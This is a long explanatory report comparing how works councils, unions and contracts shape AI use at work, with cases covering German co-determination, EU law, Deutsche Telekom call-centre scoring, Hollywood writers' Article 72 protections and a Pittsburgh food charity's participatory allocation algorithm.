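Employers complain that co-determination delays digital projects. Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026), written by a law firm for employers, says that section 87(1) no. 6 often creates significant administrative work and can delay such projects. The governing coalition took up the complaint in July 2026. The Bundesregierung's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026) promises to make it simpler and faster to introduce software, updates and technical equipment, in line with works councils' rights. It asks employers' associations and unions to propose how to do this, possibly through changes to the Works Constitution Act.

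Updates are hard to cover in an agreement. A council can examine a machine tool once, but the vendor of the rota assistant may change the underlying model every few months. If the clinic has to renegotiate after each update, it may run outdated software for half the year. Without any renegotiation, the council's agreement may soon no longer match the system in use. The clinic could avoid both problems with an agreement that allows routine updates and requires new talks when an update adds a new kind of data or a new permission.

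How much delay councils cause is harder to establish. Orrick gives no figures, and law firms hear mostly about the projects that run into trouble. BDA's *KI am Arbeitsplatz* (2026), a position paper by the confederation of German employers' associations, cites a survey in which 85% of firms called data protection the greatest obstacle to AI and 81% feared further legal restrictions. It offers no comparable figure for works councils. The rapid spread of AI in the Weizenbaum survey shows that firms with councils can adopt AI quickly, but they might have adopted it faster without councils. A delay may also be worthwhile if the council uses it to remove a harmful feature.

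The DGB, Germany's trade union confederation, says joint approaches work well at employers such as IBM, Bosch and Deutsche Telekom, which see them as in their own interest, but haven't spread. It wants councils to have a say before the employer buys a system. Under its proposals, councils could force an employer to conclude a framework agreement on how it introduces AI, and several information rights, including those on work organisation and staff planning, would become co-determination rights. Councils' rights would also apply when an outside company runs the system.

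The DGB also demands an impact assessment in every firm that uses AI, covering jobs, health, training and responsibility. It wants a new law that would generally forbid monitoring of performance and behaviour, ban AI forecasts of an employee's performance, and stop employers from using unlawfully processed data against staff. For the clinic's nurses, the last rule would make a promise about swap requests more secure, because the manager could not rely on data she should never have looked at.

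Parts of this programme could also help employers. The DGB proposes a traffic-light system that sorts AI applications by risk, so that a translation tool would need less negotiation than software for rating staff. But extending co-determination to planning would give councils a veto over decisions on which employers now only have to consult. The gap the Weizenbaum survey found at the planning stage supports the DGB's diagnosis but does not show that a veto is the right remedy, because many employers are not yet consulting councils as the law already requires.

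Klengel (2026) makes a different case for reform in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*. Klengel directs a labour law institute at the Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the unions. He thinks works councils are doing their best to reduce the risks of AI but will need standards set above company level. The clinic's council of five would find it hard to assess a large software company's model on its own, even with an expert.

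Employers and unions were further apart by autumn. In September 2026 employers called for limits on works councils' involvement in certain cases so that companies could act more freely in crises and restructuring (dpa-AFX, *Arbeitgeber*, 2026). IG Metall rejected the proposals (dpa-AFX, *IG Metall*, 2026). In December the DGB and the BDA agreed on a joint position about the economic opportunities of AI. They failed to agree on co-determination, the subject on which the government most needed an answer (*DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung*, 2026).

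### France: consultation with a deadline

French works councils have no veto over AI, but a court can stop a system when an employer cuts consultation short. Employers with at least 50 staff must consult the council before introducing new technology. The council can bring in an expert before giving its opinion, which does not bind the employer. If it gives no opinion within one month, or two if it uses an expert, the law treats its opinion as negative and the employer may proceed.

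In February 2025 the court in Nanterre, near Paris, heard a case about a company that had begun what it called a pilot phase of several AI tools while still consulting its council on them. The company argued that the pilot was only an experiment. The judge disagreed, because employees were already using the tools, at least in part, and suspended the tools until the consultation was complete, under threat of a financial penalty.

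For a few weeks the result looks much like a German injunction. Afterwards, the French employer may reject all of the council's suggestions and switch the tools back on. A German employer in a dispute over monitoring would still need its works council's agreement or a decision of the conciliation board. The French procedure gives employers the predictable timetable that German firms want, and it protects the council's chance to be heard before a pilot becomes normal practice.

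### EU rules on informing and consulting workers

EU law is closer to the French model than to the German one. The general directive on information and consultation gives employees in larger firms a right to be heard, but not a veto, on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. The BDA accepts that this covers the introduction of AI. A separate directive on health and safety requires employers to consult workers when they plan and introduce new technology, but it does not give workers a veto either.

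The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds a narrower duty. Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk AI system at the workplace, but does not require it to consult them. High-risk systems include those that recruit staff, evaluate their performance, or allocate tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits. The rota assistant could fall into this group if it used sickness records to decide who gets which shift, and might fall outside it if it used only contracts and qualifications.

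The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its "digital omnibus" package, postponing the rules for high-risk systems in employment until 2 December 2027 at the latest. German works councils would lose little from the delay because section 90 already entitles them to more information, and earlier, but employees without a council would lose more. The AI Act also allows member states to adopt rules that protect workers better, and the DGB wants Germany to use this freedom to extend co-determination.

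The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Platforms must explain their automated monitoring and decision systems, have people oversee them, and inform and consult workers' representatives about introducing or substantially changing them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. An agency nurse who takes shifts through an app might benefit, but the clinic's permanent nurses would not, even if similar software assigned their shifts.

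The EU's planned Quality Jobs Act could narrow that difference. In February 2026 it was only an announcement, and the Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. The BDA opposes new EU rules on AI at work, arguing that existing laws already overlap and that the platform rules do not suit other sectors. It prefers collective agreements, which it says better fit each industry's needs.

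## Call centres: who may use the scores an AI gives each call

Call centres were among the most closely monitored workplaces even before AI, when supervisors listened to a sample of each agent's calls. Software can now transcribe and grade every call. Unions and works councils in several countries have negotiated over what the grades are used for, so call centres can be used to compare worker representatives with different amounts of power.

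### What the software does during a call

Suppose an agent called Mira works for a telephone company, and a man rings to cancel his late wife's contract. Mira is on shift because forecasting software predicted how many people would ring that morning, and a routing program assigned this caller to her. As they talk, speech recognition software transcribes the call, and an assistant on her screen searches the company's help pages and suggests what to say. A scoring program checks whether she follows the script, rates her tone of voice and predicts how satisfied the customer will be.

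A call centre's script requires agents to end every call with a special offer. Mira, an agent, leaves it out, and the AI scores her call 58 out of 100. Portside's *‘Constantly Monitored’* reports that such systems often give failing scores to agents who depart from the script.

How a score of 58 affects Mira depends on a few settings. Her employer may keep scores for each agent or only for each team, and may show them to her team leader or only to her. If the company deletes a score after a week, it can't be used in a dismissal case a year later. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* found that some employers used AI feedback only for coaching, while others used it directly in performance evaluations. Agents who received it as coaching could remember the circumstances of a call and ignore advice that made no sense. Evaluations often left out those circumstances, which made the results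 somewhat arbitrary. A spreadsheet that calculates Mira's bonus, for example, would not include her reason for skipping the offer.

Some evidence suggests that these settings affect health. In *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization, Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier research that links stress and burnout to intensive monitoring, little control over work, and evaluations that seem opaque or unfair. One of the studies they cite examined unions' influence on monitoring and emotional exhaustion in call centres. These links, like those in Eurofound's survey, are only associations.

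Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 telecommunications call centre workers in the United Kingdom and Greece for *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work*. Many had concerns about new technologies but tended to trace them to the organisation's culture, its business model and their relationships with managers. If Mira's manager is under orders to shorten calls, hiding her score from him may not relieve much of the pressure on her.

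### Individual or pooled scores

At Deutsche Telekom, Europe's largest telecommunications company, managers may see performance data only for groups of employees. Doellgast and colleagues give the minimum group size as five, while Bargmann (2022), in *Gute IT digital mitbestimmen*, a portrait of the company's works agreements, says it must be more than five. Agents can see their own results and choose whether to share them with their team leader, who may not ask for them.

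A minimum group size alone does not hide individual scores. Suppose Mira's team of six agents averages 78. If the team leader can also find out that the other five average 82, he can work out Mira's score: 6 × 78 − 5 × 82 = 58. Under the stricter version of the rule, he could do the same with a team of seven. An agreement therefore also has to limit which reports he can run. Telekom's agreement partly does this by banning search and filter functions in ticket and workflow systems if they could identify individuals.

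Pooling scores also has drawbacks. A team leader who sees only an average of 78 cannot tell whether one agent needs help or the whole team is slightly below its usual standard. Employees may also need individual records to prove that their employer is overworking them. In Las Vegas, a hotel workers' union demanded the data from an app that assigned housekeepers their next room. A member's son wrote a program to search it, and within a couple of months the union had found hundreds of times when someone had cleaned more rooms than the contract allowed. Averages for groups of five could have hidden most of them.

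The Swedish mining company Boliden found a compromise for a system that tracks workers' positions. Its local agreements give each worker an anonymous number, which the company may link to a name only in an emergency and only after a union representative enters a password. A call centre could store Mira's scores in a similar way, so that she could use them in a dispute but her manager could not browse them.

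Small workplaces have less choice. The clinic with the rota assistant may have only three receptionists answering the phone, fewer than Telekom's minimum group size. If the clinic bought call-scoring software, its works council would have to either restrict the use of individual scores or ask the clinic to switch the scoring off.

### How Deutsche Telekom reviews AI systems

Telekom was using chatbots for customer contact early on, and in 2018 it wrote AI guidelines aimed at trust, transparency and responsible use. According to Bargmann (2025), in *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement*, it wrote them largely without the group works council, which represents employees across all its German subsidiaries. The council was more concerned with how AI would affect employees, and negotiated a second document.

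That document, Deutsche Telekom's *KI Manifest* (2022), sets much more specific limits. The company may not use AI to analyse or influence employees' emotions or mental state, to ascribe character traits to them, or to infer their political opinions, union membership or sexual orientation. Only people may make personnel decisions with significant effects. Employees affected by a system's conclusions about them can demand a review, and they can report misuse without risking their jobs.

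The ban on analysing emotions would rule out Mira's tone-of-voice rating if it were designed to detect whether she was annoyed or bored. Doellgast and colleagues report that other Telekom agreements prohibit using speech analytics to monitor employees' emotions, prohibit the direct introduction of AI coaching apps, and regulate when and for how long team leaders may listen to calls.

The differences between the 2018 guidelines and the manifesto are good evidence that the works council influenced the configuration. Management might have adopted some of the limits anyway, because the EU was drafting its AI Act at the time. The Act now bans systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data such as their voices, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Telekom's agents had this protection before the Act and no longer depend on their works council for it. The Act does not, however,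 require employers to pool scores.

Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues (2024) describe in *Human-centered AI through employee participation* how Telekom sorts proposed systems by the harm they could do to employees.

| Level | Kind of system | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no potential for harm | No separate rules |
| 2 | Some potential for harm, because it reduces employees' freedom to decide | Management must meet transparency duties and assess the risks |
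| 3 and 4 | Regular or significant potential for harm, for instance through sensors that record behaviour | The system needs approval in advance, or the company may not use it |
| 5 | Could monitor behaviour or performance, with consequences for pay | The council rejects it, but may partly agree if a review rules out such monitoring |

A program that calculated Mira's bonus from her call scores would be at level 5. The council might accept it if a review showed that it could not produce individual results.

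The review relies on a form called a system profile, which Telekom introduced because the old procedure had become unworkable. The council's IT committee had six weeks to examine each proposal and sometimes dealt with more than 100 at one meeting. Its chair told Bargmann that developers had come to see the council as an obstacle at the end of their projects. Telekom and the council tested a new procedure from November 2018 and made it permanent in March 2021.

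Under this procedure, the department that wants a system describes it and states whether it complies with the company-wide agreement on IT. The department must give a reason for any deviation. If management and the council see no problem, the system can go live without a separate vote. If either sees a problem, each side names negotiators. The council can veto a system that turns out to differ from its profile, and if the two sides still cannot agree, the company must remove the disputed functions. The company may not use unlawfully processed data to discipline anyone, a rule that Germany's union confederation wants for all employees.

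An AI system's profile must also describe its data sources, any plans to train it, how far it can draw conclusions on its own, and any experience of bias. A joint group of experts, four from each side, advises on high-risk systems and disputed classifications. Each side must vote as a bloc, so the group probably cannot recommend anything that either side opposes.

Telekom has also partly addressed the problem of frequent updates. Vendors of online collaboration software may announce exactly what a new version contains only a few weeks ahead, which is too late for a normal review. A 2021 agreement lets the company keep using such software provisionally under the general rules while the two sides immediately negotiate over any new function. If they fail to agree, the consequences range from a temporary block to switching the system off.

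Bargmann reports that the negotiations over the new procedure involved little conflict, because management wanted faster approvals and the council wanted less paperwork. Some council members doubted that they could trust management's declarations, and agreed only because the new procedure included the veto and the right to have functions removed.

### What is known about the results at Telekom

Haipeter and colleagues studied company documents and interviewed works council members. These sources are sound evidence of what the rules are and how the two sides reached them, but they cannot show whether team leaders obey the rules or whether agents are less stressed. The council members had also helped to write the agreements they were describing. The researchers noted that the arrangements were still in a learning phase a year after the manifesto, and called for more research on how they work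 in practice.

Council members said they had rarely used the veto, and when they had, it was often only because of a misunderstanding. Perhaps managers now leave out functions that the council would reject. The council may also miss violations, because it relies on what management writes in the profile. Bargmann found that the council's wish for its own access to systems causes an argument in every new project. Management objects that councils hardly use such access where they have it, and Bargmann agrees that many council members still lack the necessary IT skills.

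He also reports that by September 2025 the expert group had checked five AI applications already in use, which was the number of trial reviews the manifesto had planned. By comparison, the council's IT committee handles up to 150 cases of all kinds at one meeting. So for most systems, much depends on whether the profile is accurate.

The best evidence of benefits comes from Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, which Doellgast wrote with Nell Geiser, the research director of an American communications union. Telekom's agents could choose whether to use an AI assistant that looks up information during calls. Most did, and agents helped correct its mistakes. Under a 2024 agreement, agents choose shifts and an AI system then builds the duty roster. Workers broadly welcomed this arrangement because it helped them fit their jobs around their families,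 and management got more flexible staffing.

Managers reported that service quality scores were rising and fewer customers had to call back about an unsolved problem. Doellgast and Geiser think this helps agents too, since angry customers are a common cause of stress. These results, especially the corrections to the assistant, fit the claim that participation improves systems. But Doellgast and Geiser give no figures for the changes and don't compare Telekom with a similar company, and its service may have improved for other reasons.

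There is also evidence for the legitimacy claim. The manifesto openly aims to build trust in AI and reduce reservations about it. Works council members at Telekom and at IBM's German company told Doellgast and colleagues that their agreements had made employees more positive about AI systems and that health and safety had improved. Telekom restricted the monitoring, so employees had good reason to trust the systems more.

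### Norway, North America and elsewhere

Norwegian unions won similar limits without a German-style veto. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2022) compares contact centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. Worker representatives at both protected employees' privacy and their freedom to decide how they worked. The researchers attribute this to different sources of power, including co-determination, the enforcement of data protection law and established cooperation between unions and management.

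At the Norwegian company, the conflict began over video monitoring. The union complained to the national data protection authority, which found that the monitoring violated employees' privacy rights. Negotiations then became more cooperative. The company consulted the unions about a training platform that detects gaps in agents' skills, and a joint taskforce limited how far AI speech analytics could be used to identify individual performance.

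In the United States, data protection law is weaker and many state privacy laws cover only consumers. The Communications Workers of America, the union Geiser works for, has relied on contracts. Its agreements at major telecommunications companies and airlines limit employers' power to discipline agents who miss time targets, such as an average call length, and require employers to use the data primarily for training. The union negotiated many of these clauses for older monitoring technology, and they still protect agents now that AI assesses their tone and use of the script.

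Unlike Telekom's agreements, these American contracts may let a supervisor see that Mira scored 58, even if they forbid him to punish her for it. He could still give her worse shifts and offer another reason, and her union would have to prove the connection. A supervisor at Telekom would not have her score unless she gave it to him. But the American arrangement also lets a good supervisor offer help that Mira hasn't asked for.

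In a 2026 interview with the DeGroote School of Business, Sean O'Brady, who co-wrote the comparison with Norway, pointed to another weakness. Many agents like working from home and do not want to risk losing it, so they are less willing to strike. Unions have still won limits on digital monitoring, as well as protection from layoffs and arbitrary dismissal.

In 2022 Italian unions reached an agreement with the telecommunications companies Wind and TIM over Afiniti, a program that uses AI to match customers with agents. The companies may not use it to monitor individual performance. In March 2025 the outsourcing company Konecta Italia signed an AI agreement with a union. Partnership on AI's *How an Italian trade union won AI protections for call center workers* describes it as the country's first at company level. The case study attributes the union's leverage to Italy's industry-wide bargaining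 and its laws requiring negotiation over new technology.

Agents who work for contractors are usually in a weaker position, because the client company makes many of the decisions. The South Korean bank KB used about 1,000 agents employed by five contractors. In December 2023 it announced that it would end two of the contracts, which would have put 240 agents out of work. Their union blamed AI chatbots, which had reduced customer contacts by 30%, and set up a protest tent outside the bank. Politicians, the press and the union of the bank's own employees took up the case, and KB kept both contractors. In Doellgast and colleagues' account, the campaign saved the jobs but gave agents no say over the software.

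A say in decisions about AI might be useful to call centre workers. *S. Korea* (Lee, 2026) reports on a Korean study in which call centre workers' conditions worsened after AI arrived. The workers also had to do more emotional labour, the effort of controlling their feelings for customers' sake.

### Participation, law or union strength

Telekom is an unusual employer. It used to belong to the state, which still held nearly 32% of the shares in 2022, and almost 80% of its employees were union members. It also develops some of its own software. Bargmann, like Haipeter and colleagues, expects works councils to have more influence over software developed in-house than over products from outside suppliers.

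The Works Constitution Act alone does not produce rules like Telekom's. Siemens operates under the same law, and experts from IG Metall supported its works council, yet in 2023 it had no comprehensive AI agreement. Haipeter and colleagues found that the council was still reacting to systems after the company had introduced them. The council had won data protection guidelines and short descriptions of each AI application, known as AI cards.

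A works council without Telekom's long tradition of partnership can still use the law to obtain a similar limit. Amazon's Alexa business in Germany and its works council took a dispute to an arbitration board, and in 2020 they agreed to keep performance data generated by algorithms out of decisions on promotion and dismissal.

Doellgast and colleagues argue that negotiations over AI work best when employers cannot easily escape their obligations, workers have strong institutions for collective voice, and unions also defend people in insecure jobs. The first condition matters because a company that has agreed to pool its agents' scores could otherwise send calls to a contractor that scores each agent individually. A 2010 agreement at Telekom reduced this danger by requiring the company to use automation to cut subcontracting first. This also gave its own agents some job security, so they had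 less reason to resist more efficient software.

The effects of participation and law are hard to separate in these cases, because representatives use legal rights to get employers to negotiate. The law required Telekom to get the council's agreement to software that could monitor agents. But no statute requires employers to let agents keep their scores from their team leaders or ignore the AI assistant, and unions settled for different terms in the American contracts. Participation probably had its clearest effect on these details, within limits set by the law and the union's strength.

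Comparisons between countries cannot measure that effect precisely, because law, unions and employers all differ. Comparing Telekom's own agents with contractors' agents who answer calls from the same customers would be more informative. Both groups would work under German law, but Telekom's works agreements would cover only its own employees. Researchers would still have to allow for differences in pay, training and the difficulty of the calls.

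## Hollywood writers: rules on AI won by a strike

US screenwriters, who have no works council, get their rights over AI from a contract between their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), and the film and television studios. The Guild won the contract's first AI rules in 2023, after a 148-day strike.

A works council would suit screenwriters badly, because few of them stay at one workplace for long. Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* compares them to independent contractors, because they look for television jobs season by season and sell film scripts freelance. The Writers Guild of America represents about 11,500 writers and bargains with all the major studios together, through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents more than 350 producers. Their contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement,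 sets minimum pay and other obligations for the studios. Individual writers can negotiate better terms, but no studio in the alliance can undercut the others by offering worse ones.

The Guild's contract usually runs for three years. American unions generally promise not to strike while a contract is in force, so the Guild has the most power when its contract expires. The previous contract happened to expire in May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release. Henerson (2026), writing in the Guild's magazine, describes studios looking for ways to get more work from fewer writers, with AI as a looming threat.

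A WGA (2023) table for members compares the two sides' positions just before the strike with the final deal. The Guild had demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that AI text not count as source material, and that nobody train AI on members' scripts. The studios rejected all of this and offered an annual meeting about new technology. They said the subject needed more discussion, partly because AI material could not be copyrighted. By September they had accepted detailed rules on writing and source material, but not a ban on training.

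The strike was also about pay, staffing and streaming, so the AI rules alone do not account for its cost to either side. Directors obtained an AI clause without striking. Their union, the DGA (2023), reported that studios would meet with it twice a year about AI and would not assign its members' duties to generative AI. But the directors settled in June, a month into the writers' strike, when the studios had good reason to avoid a second dispute.

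### The terms of 2023

The AI rules are in Article 72 of the contract, which the WGA (2023) published in full. They mainly cover generative AI, meaning systems that learn patterns from data and produce content. The definition leaves out "traditional AI", such as software for visual effects or analysis. Most of the rules would therefore probably not cover a program that predicts which scripts will earn the most money, although it could affect a writer's career more than a chatbot.

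Under Article 72, AI is not a writer, and its output is not "literary material", the contract's term for what writers produce. If a studio gives a writer unpublished AI text to work from, that text does not count as source material either, whereas a novel she was adapting would. A writer quoted in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* said that AI output "does not stand on its own" the way a book does. Studios may still generate any number of scripts with AI, but they may not use them to reduce a writer's pay or credit.

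Writers may use AI themselves if the company agrees and they follow its policies. The script then counts as the writer's own literary material, even if a chatbot produced some of it. The same paragraph from ChatGPT can therefore have a different status depending on whether an executive or the writer asked for it. This makes sense as a rule about pay and credit, but it does not limit how much of a film AI may write.

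A company may not require a writer to use a program that generates literary material, though it may require other programs, such as one that checks a script for plagiarism. Each writer can refuse to use a generative program without waiting for a committee or an arbitration board to back her. Refusing is harder when she is looking for work, because a studio can choose someone who likes AI without having to explain why.

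Companies must also tell writers when they give them AI material. The WGA's guide for members, *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, says this includes AI-generated notes on a script. Article 72 is worded more narrowly. It covers unpublished AI text that the company tells a writer to use as the basis for her script, so a studio could argue that it does not cover notes on a draft.

Finally, if the Guild asks, each company must meet with it at least twice a year to discuss how the company uses and plans to use generative AI. The discussions can be confidential, and the company does not have to change its plans afterwards. This part of the contract resembles consultation, unlike the rules on pay and refusal, which bind the company.

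Winning enforceable limits on AI does not seem to have made writers like it more. The writer LAist quoted said that every writer he knew "loathes it", and that the clause on voluntary use was there in case good uses appeared later. His remark is only one person's impression, but it fits poorly with the idea that participation mainly produces acceptance.

### A studio hands over an AI draft

Suppose a studio has a chatbot write a complete screenplay for a film budgeted at more than $5 million, then hires Dana to rewrite it. The studio must tell her that AI produced the draft.

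If another writer had produced the draft, the studio would owe Dana at least $46,152, the minimum for a rewrite until May 2027, according to AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026). Because a chatbot produced it, Article 72 entitles her to the minimum for a whole screenplay, $103,822, plus the $23,077 that the contract adds when a writer has no assigned material (material from the studio to work from). Her minimum is therefore $126,899, the same amount the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) lists for an original screenplay.

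| Dana's job | Minimum, budget of $5 million or more | Minimum, smaller budget |
|---|---|---|
| Write an original screenplay | $126,899 | $61,990 |
| Rewrite an unpublished AI draft | $126,899 | $61,990 |
| Rewrite another writer's screenplay | $46,152 | $30,273 |
| Replace nearly all of another writer's screenplay (a "page-one rewrite") | $57,500 | $31,500 |

The chatbot's draft doesn't lower the minimum the studio must pay Dana, though it might still save time. Under a similar rule at the clinic, the assistant could draft the rota, but the clinic would still pay the practice manager for the whole Thursday she used to spend on it. The studio also can't pay Dana less by calling her work a page-one rewrite, a category the 2026 contract introduced, because that category applies to an assigned screenplay, and an AI draft is not assigned material for pay purposes.

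Dana would probably also be entitled to a further paid rewrite, worth at least another $46,152. The contract guarantees one to writers whom a studio hires for a first draft at up to 225% of the minimum, a limit the Guild raised from 200% in 2026. Dana is paid 100% of the minimum.

The contract treats Dana as the first writer for the purpose of credit. If the studio later hires Ben to revise her version, he receives the ordinary minimum for a rewrite, and whoever decides the credit must consider her script but not the chatbot's. She also remains eligible for "separated rights", which can include payments for sequels even though the studio owns the script.

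The rule on source material also affects writers' later income. The WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that television writers who adapted source material used to receive only about two-thirds of the fixed residual (a payment for reusing an episode) that a writer with full credit received. Without Article 72, a studio might have cut a writer's residuals by giving her an AI story to adapt. The 2026 contract reduces this risk by giving the adapting writer the full amount if nobody else receives a story credit.

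Dana's protection has one gap, because the rules on her pay and credit apply only if nobody has already published or otherwise exploited the AI text. Studios have promised not to publish AI text in order to evade the rules. But if a studio bought the film rights to an AI-written novel that a stranger had put on sale, the promise might not help her.

### Training, licensing and the 2026 contract

Article 72 leaves the dispute over training AI on scripts unresolved. In it, both sides acknowledge that the law is uncertain and reserve their rights. Studios usually own the copyright in scripts they commission, but some writers keep certain rights in their work. The Guild may argue that training infringes those rights, and the studios may dispute this. The 2023 contract did not oblige a studio to tell the Guild if it sold an AI company access to its scripts.

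When the contract came up for renewal in 2026, the two sides reached a four-year deal after about three weeks of talks, which Fortune (2026) called a surprise. Before the terms were public, Ulaby (2026) reported for NPR that people expected new rules on matters such as licensing for AI training.

The clause that the WGA (2026) published is modest. A company must notify the Guild in writing if it licenses scripts for AI training, and must meet to discuss the licence if the Guild asks. They may talk about payment for writers, but the clause does not require any. The duty to notify also depends on four conditions:

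- The licence goes to an outside company that is not affiliated with the studio.
- The studio receives payment for it.
- The AI system is commercially available to the public.
- The purpose of the training is to create new outputs.

Under this clause, a studio would not have to notify anyone if it trained its own private model on its archive. Amazon would also not have to give notice if its film studio licensed scripts to the part of the company that develops AI. The clause also does not require notice before the studio signs a licence, so the Guild may learn of the licence too late to influence it. Norwegian shop stewards had a better right in 1975, because management had to inform them early enough to respond.

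The WGA's summary for members says the clause applies when companies license scripts or the productions based on them. The clause itself mentions only literary material, so the WGA and the companies could disagree about whether it covers a studio that licenses its finished films but not the scripts.

All the 2023 protections remain in force. The section on meetings and licences now also states that it does not waive the studios' rights under the National Labor Relations Act, the main American law on collective bargaining. The 2023 version preserved only the Guild's rights.

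Health insurance probably explains why the Guild did not push harder on AI. The Guild's summary calls its health fund a key focus of the talks, after years of 13% annual increases in the cost of its main plan. The deal should bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. According to the Guild's FAQ, the negotiators accepted a fourth year to get these contributions. The employers wanted longer contracts for stability, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), which describes the actors' negotiations that year.

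A union that bargains over everything at once has to weigh rules on AI against help with medical bills, and its members may reasonably prefer the help. But the Guild's contract now runs until 1 May 2030, and unless the studios agree to reopen it, the Guild will have to apply today's wording to whatever AI can do by then. A German works council, by contrast, can use its veto whenever the employer wants to introduce another system that could monitor staff.

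### Compliance and disputes

The WGA relies heavily on writers to report problems. Its page *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in November 2026, asks members to get in touch if a company has asked them to use AI or has given them AI material. Members can also write to a WGA advisory committee. When members ratified the 2026 contract, Tom Fontana, president of the union's eastern branch, said in a statement published by the WGA that enforcement would be the next task.

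The November page lists many letters, legal briefs and policy submissions, but no grievance or arbitration over Article 72. Studios may be obeying the rules, the two sides may be settling complaints privately, or writers may not be noticing violations. Dana cannot reliably tell whether a chatbot wrote a draft she reads, and if the executive who sent it says he wrote it himself, she may never find out. The twice-yearly meetings could help the Guild spot such cases, depending on what the studios choose to reveal.

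The Guild's public disputes are about AI training. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney and Netflix, asking them to stop what it called the theft of writers' work by AI developers. It needed the studios to act because they own most of the copyrights. In October 2026 it joined other organisations in supporting The New York Times in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. Writers and studios can be allies on this issue, unless a studio decides that selling a licence is more profitable than suing.

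Some studios ask writers to let AI software transcribe their pitches, the meetings in which writers try to sell an idea. Article 72 does not mention this use, and its right to refuse concerns programs that generate scripts, so it does not clearly cover a program that records what a writer says. The Guild tells members to refuse, because a transcript would give the studio written material it had not paid for. A famous writer can do so without much risk, but someone pitching for the first time may worry about seeming difficult.

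### A contract with a single employer

In December 2023, ZeniMax, which belongs to Microsoft, agreed to notify its video game testers' union when AI might affect members' work, and to bargain over the effects if the union asked. The union is part of the Communications Workers of America, which also negotiated the call centre contracts.

The testers can therefore raise a new AI tool when it appears. The writers have firmer rules on the uses their negotiators foresaw in 2023, but for other uses they are mostly entitled only to a discussion. However, the Guild's contract applies to all the major studios, whereas the testers' agreement binds only ZeniMax. Rival developers could undercut ZeniMax's games if the agreement made them more expensive. The Guild also bargains with individual employers outside film and television. WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* reports "strong protections" in several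 contracts with online media companies.

### Objections from studios and on behalf of newcomers

Studios had their own reasons to limit AI. In August 2023, during the strike, a federal court ruled that a work created by AI alone could not be copyrighted. A studio that filmed a script written by AI alone might be unable to stop others from copying the script. Article 72 accordingly lets companies reject any use of AI that could endanger their copyright, and requires writers to ask before using AI.

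LRI Online's *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), a blog post by a labour relations consultancy, concludes that the article protects studios as much as writers and is not necessarily a union achievement. The studios do benefit, but in May they had offered only an annual meeting, and concern about copyright does not explain why they agreed to pay Dana $126,899 instead of $46,152. That concern may help explain why they conceded on authorship but not on training, since a ban on training would have cost them possible licensing income.

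Another criticism is that such rules protect existing members before newcomers. Article 72 sets a price for each script but does not guarantee that anyone will commission one, and the Guild says the industry now offers fewer jobs. The article also does not stop studios from using AI for the research and summaries that aspiring writers often do as assistants.

The 2023 contract protects some jobs directly by setting a minimum number of writers for most television series. The minimum is three for a season of up to six episodes, five for seven to twelve episodes, and six for longer seasons. This limits how far a studio can shrink its writing staff by using AI. But three of the writers must always be writer-producers, a senior grade, so a six-episode season need not employ any beginners. A studio can also avoid the minimum by hiring one person to write every episode.

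The pay rules work more in newcomers' favour. Established writers usually negotiate fees well above the minimum, so the extra $80,747 for reworking an AI draft matters most to someone like Dana if this is her first film. But a studio that must pay at least $126,899 for the job may prefer a writer it already knows.

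## Stakeholders who designed a food charity's allocation algorithm

In the late 2010s, 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, took part in a research project that offered its staff, volunteers, food donors and recipient organisations a say in what an allocation algorithm optimises. Hollywood writers can refuse some uses of AI, but their contract doesn't give them a say in what a system optimises.

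Shops and canteens call the charity when they have surplus food that will soon expire. An employee called a dispatcher chooses a food pantry, shelter or other non-profit organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient or came to mind first, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

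The charity wanted an algorithm that would save dispatchers time and spread the food more evenly. But many donors are in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest recipient would keep drives short but send less food to poorer neighbourhoods. The staff were unsure how to balance need against distance. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year in which the researchers helped the people involved work out the balance themselves.

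### Who took part and who chose the factors

There were 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. They were the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Everyone except the employees had answered an email from the charity, and all but one were white. Eight could attend only the first session or two, but the final algorithm still included their models.

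The people who ate the food had no vote on how it was allocated. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally did not know where the food came from, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Employees of the recipient organisations were supposed to represent them. As a result, the algorithm included a model for someone from an animal shelter but none for parents who relied on food pantries.

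Clients may have had some influence on the factors, which came from an earlier study that included interviews with them: Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, had examined what people connected with the charity considered a fair allocation. The WeBuildAI researchers kept the factors that people mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed. There were eight:

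- travel time
- the number of clients an organisation serves
- the poverty rate in the clients' neighbourhood
- its median income
- its access to fresh food
- weeks since the organisation's last donation
- donations it received in the past three months
- whether the food is a common type, such as bread

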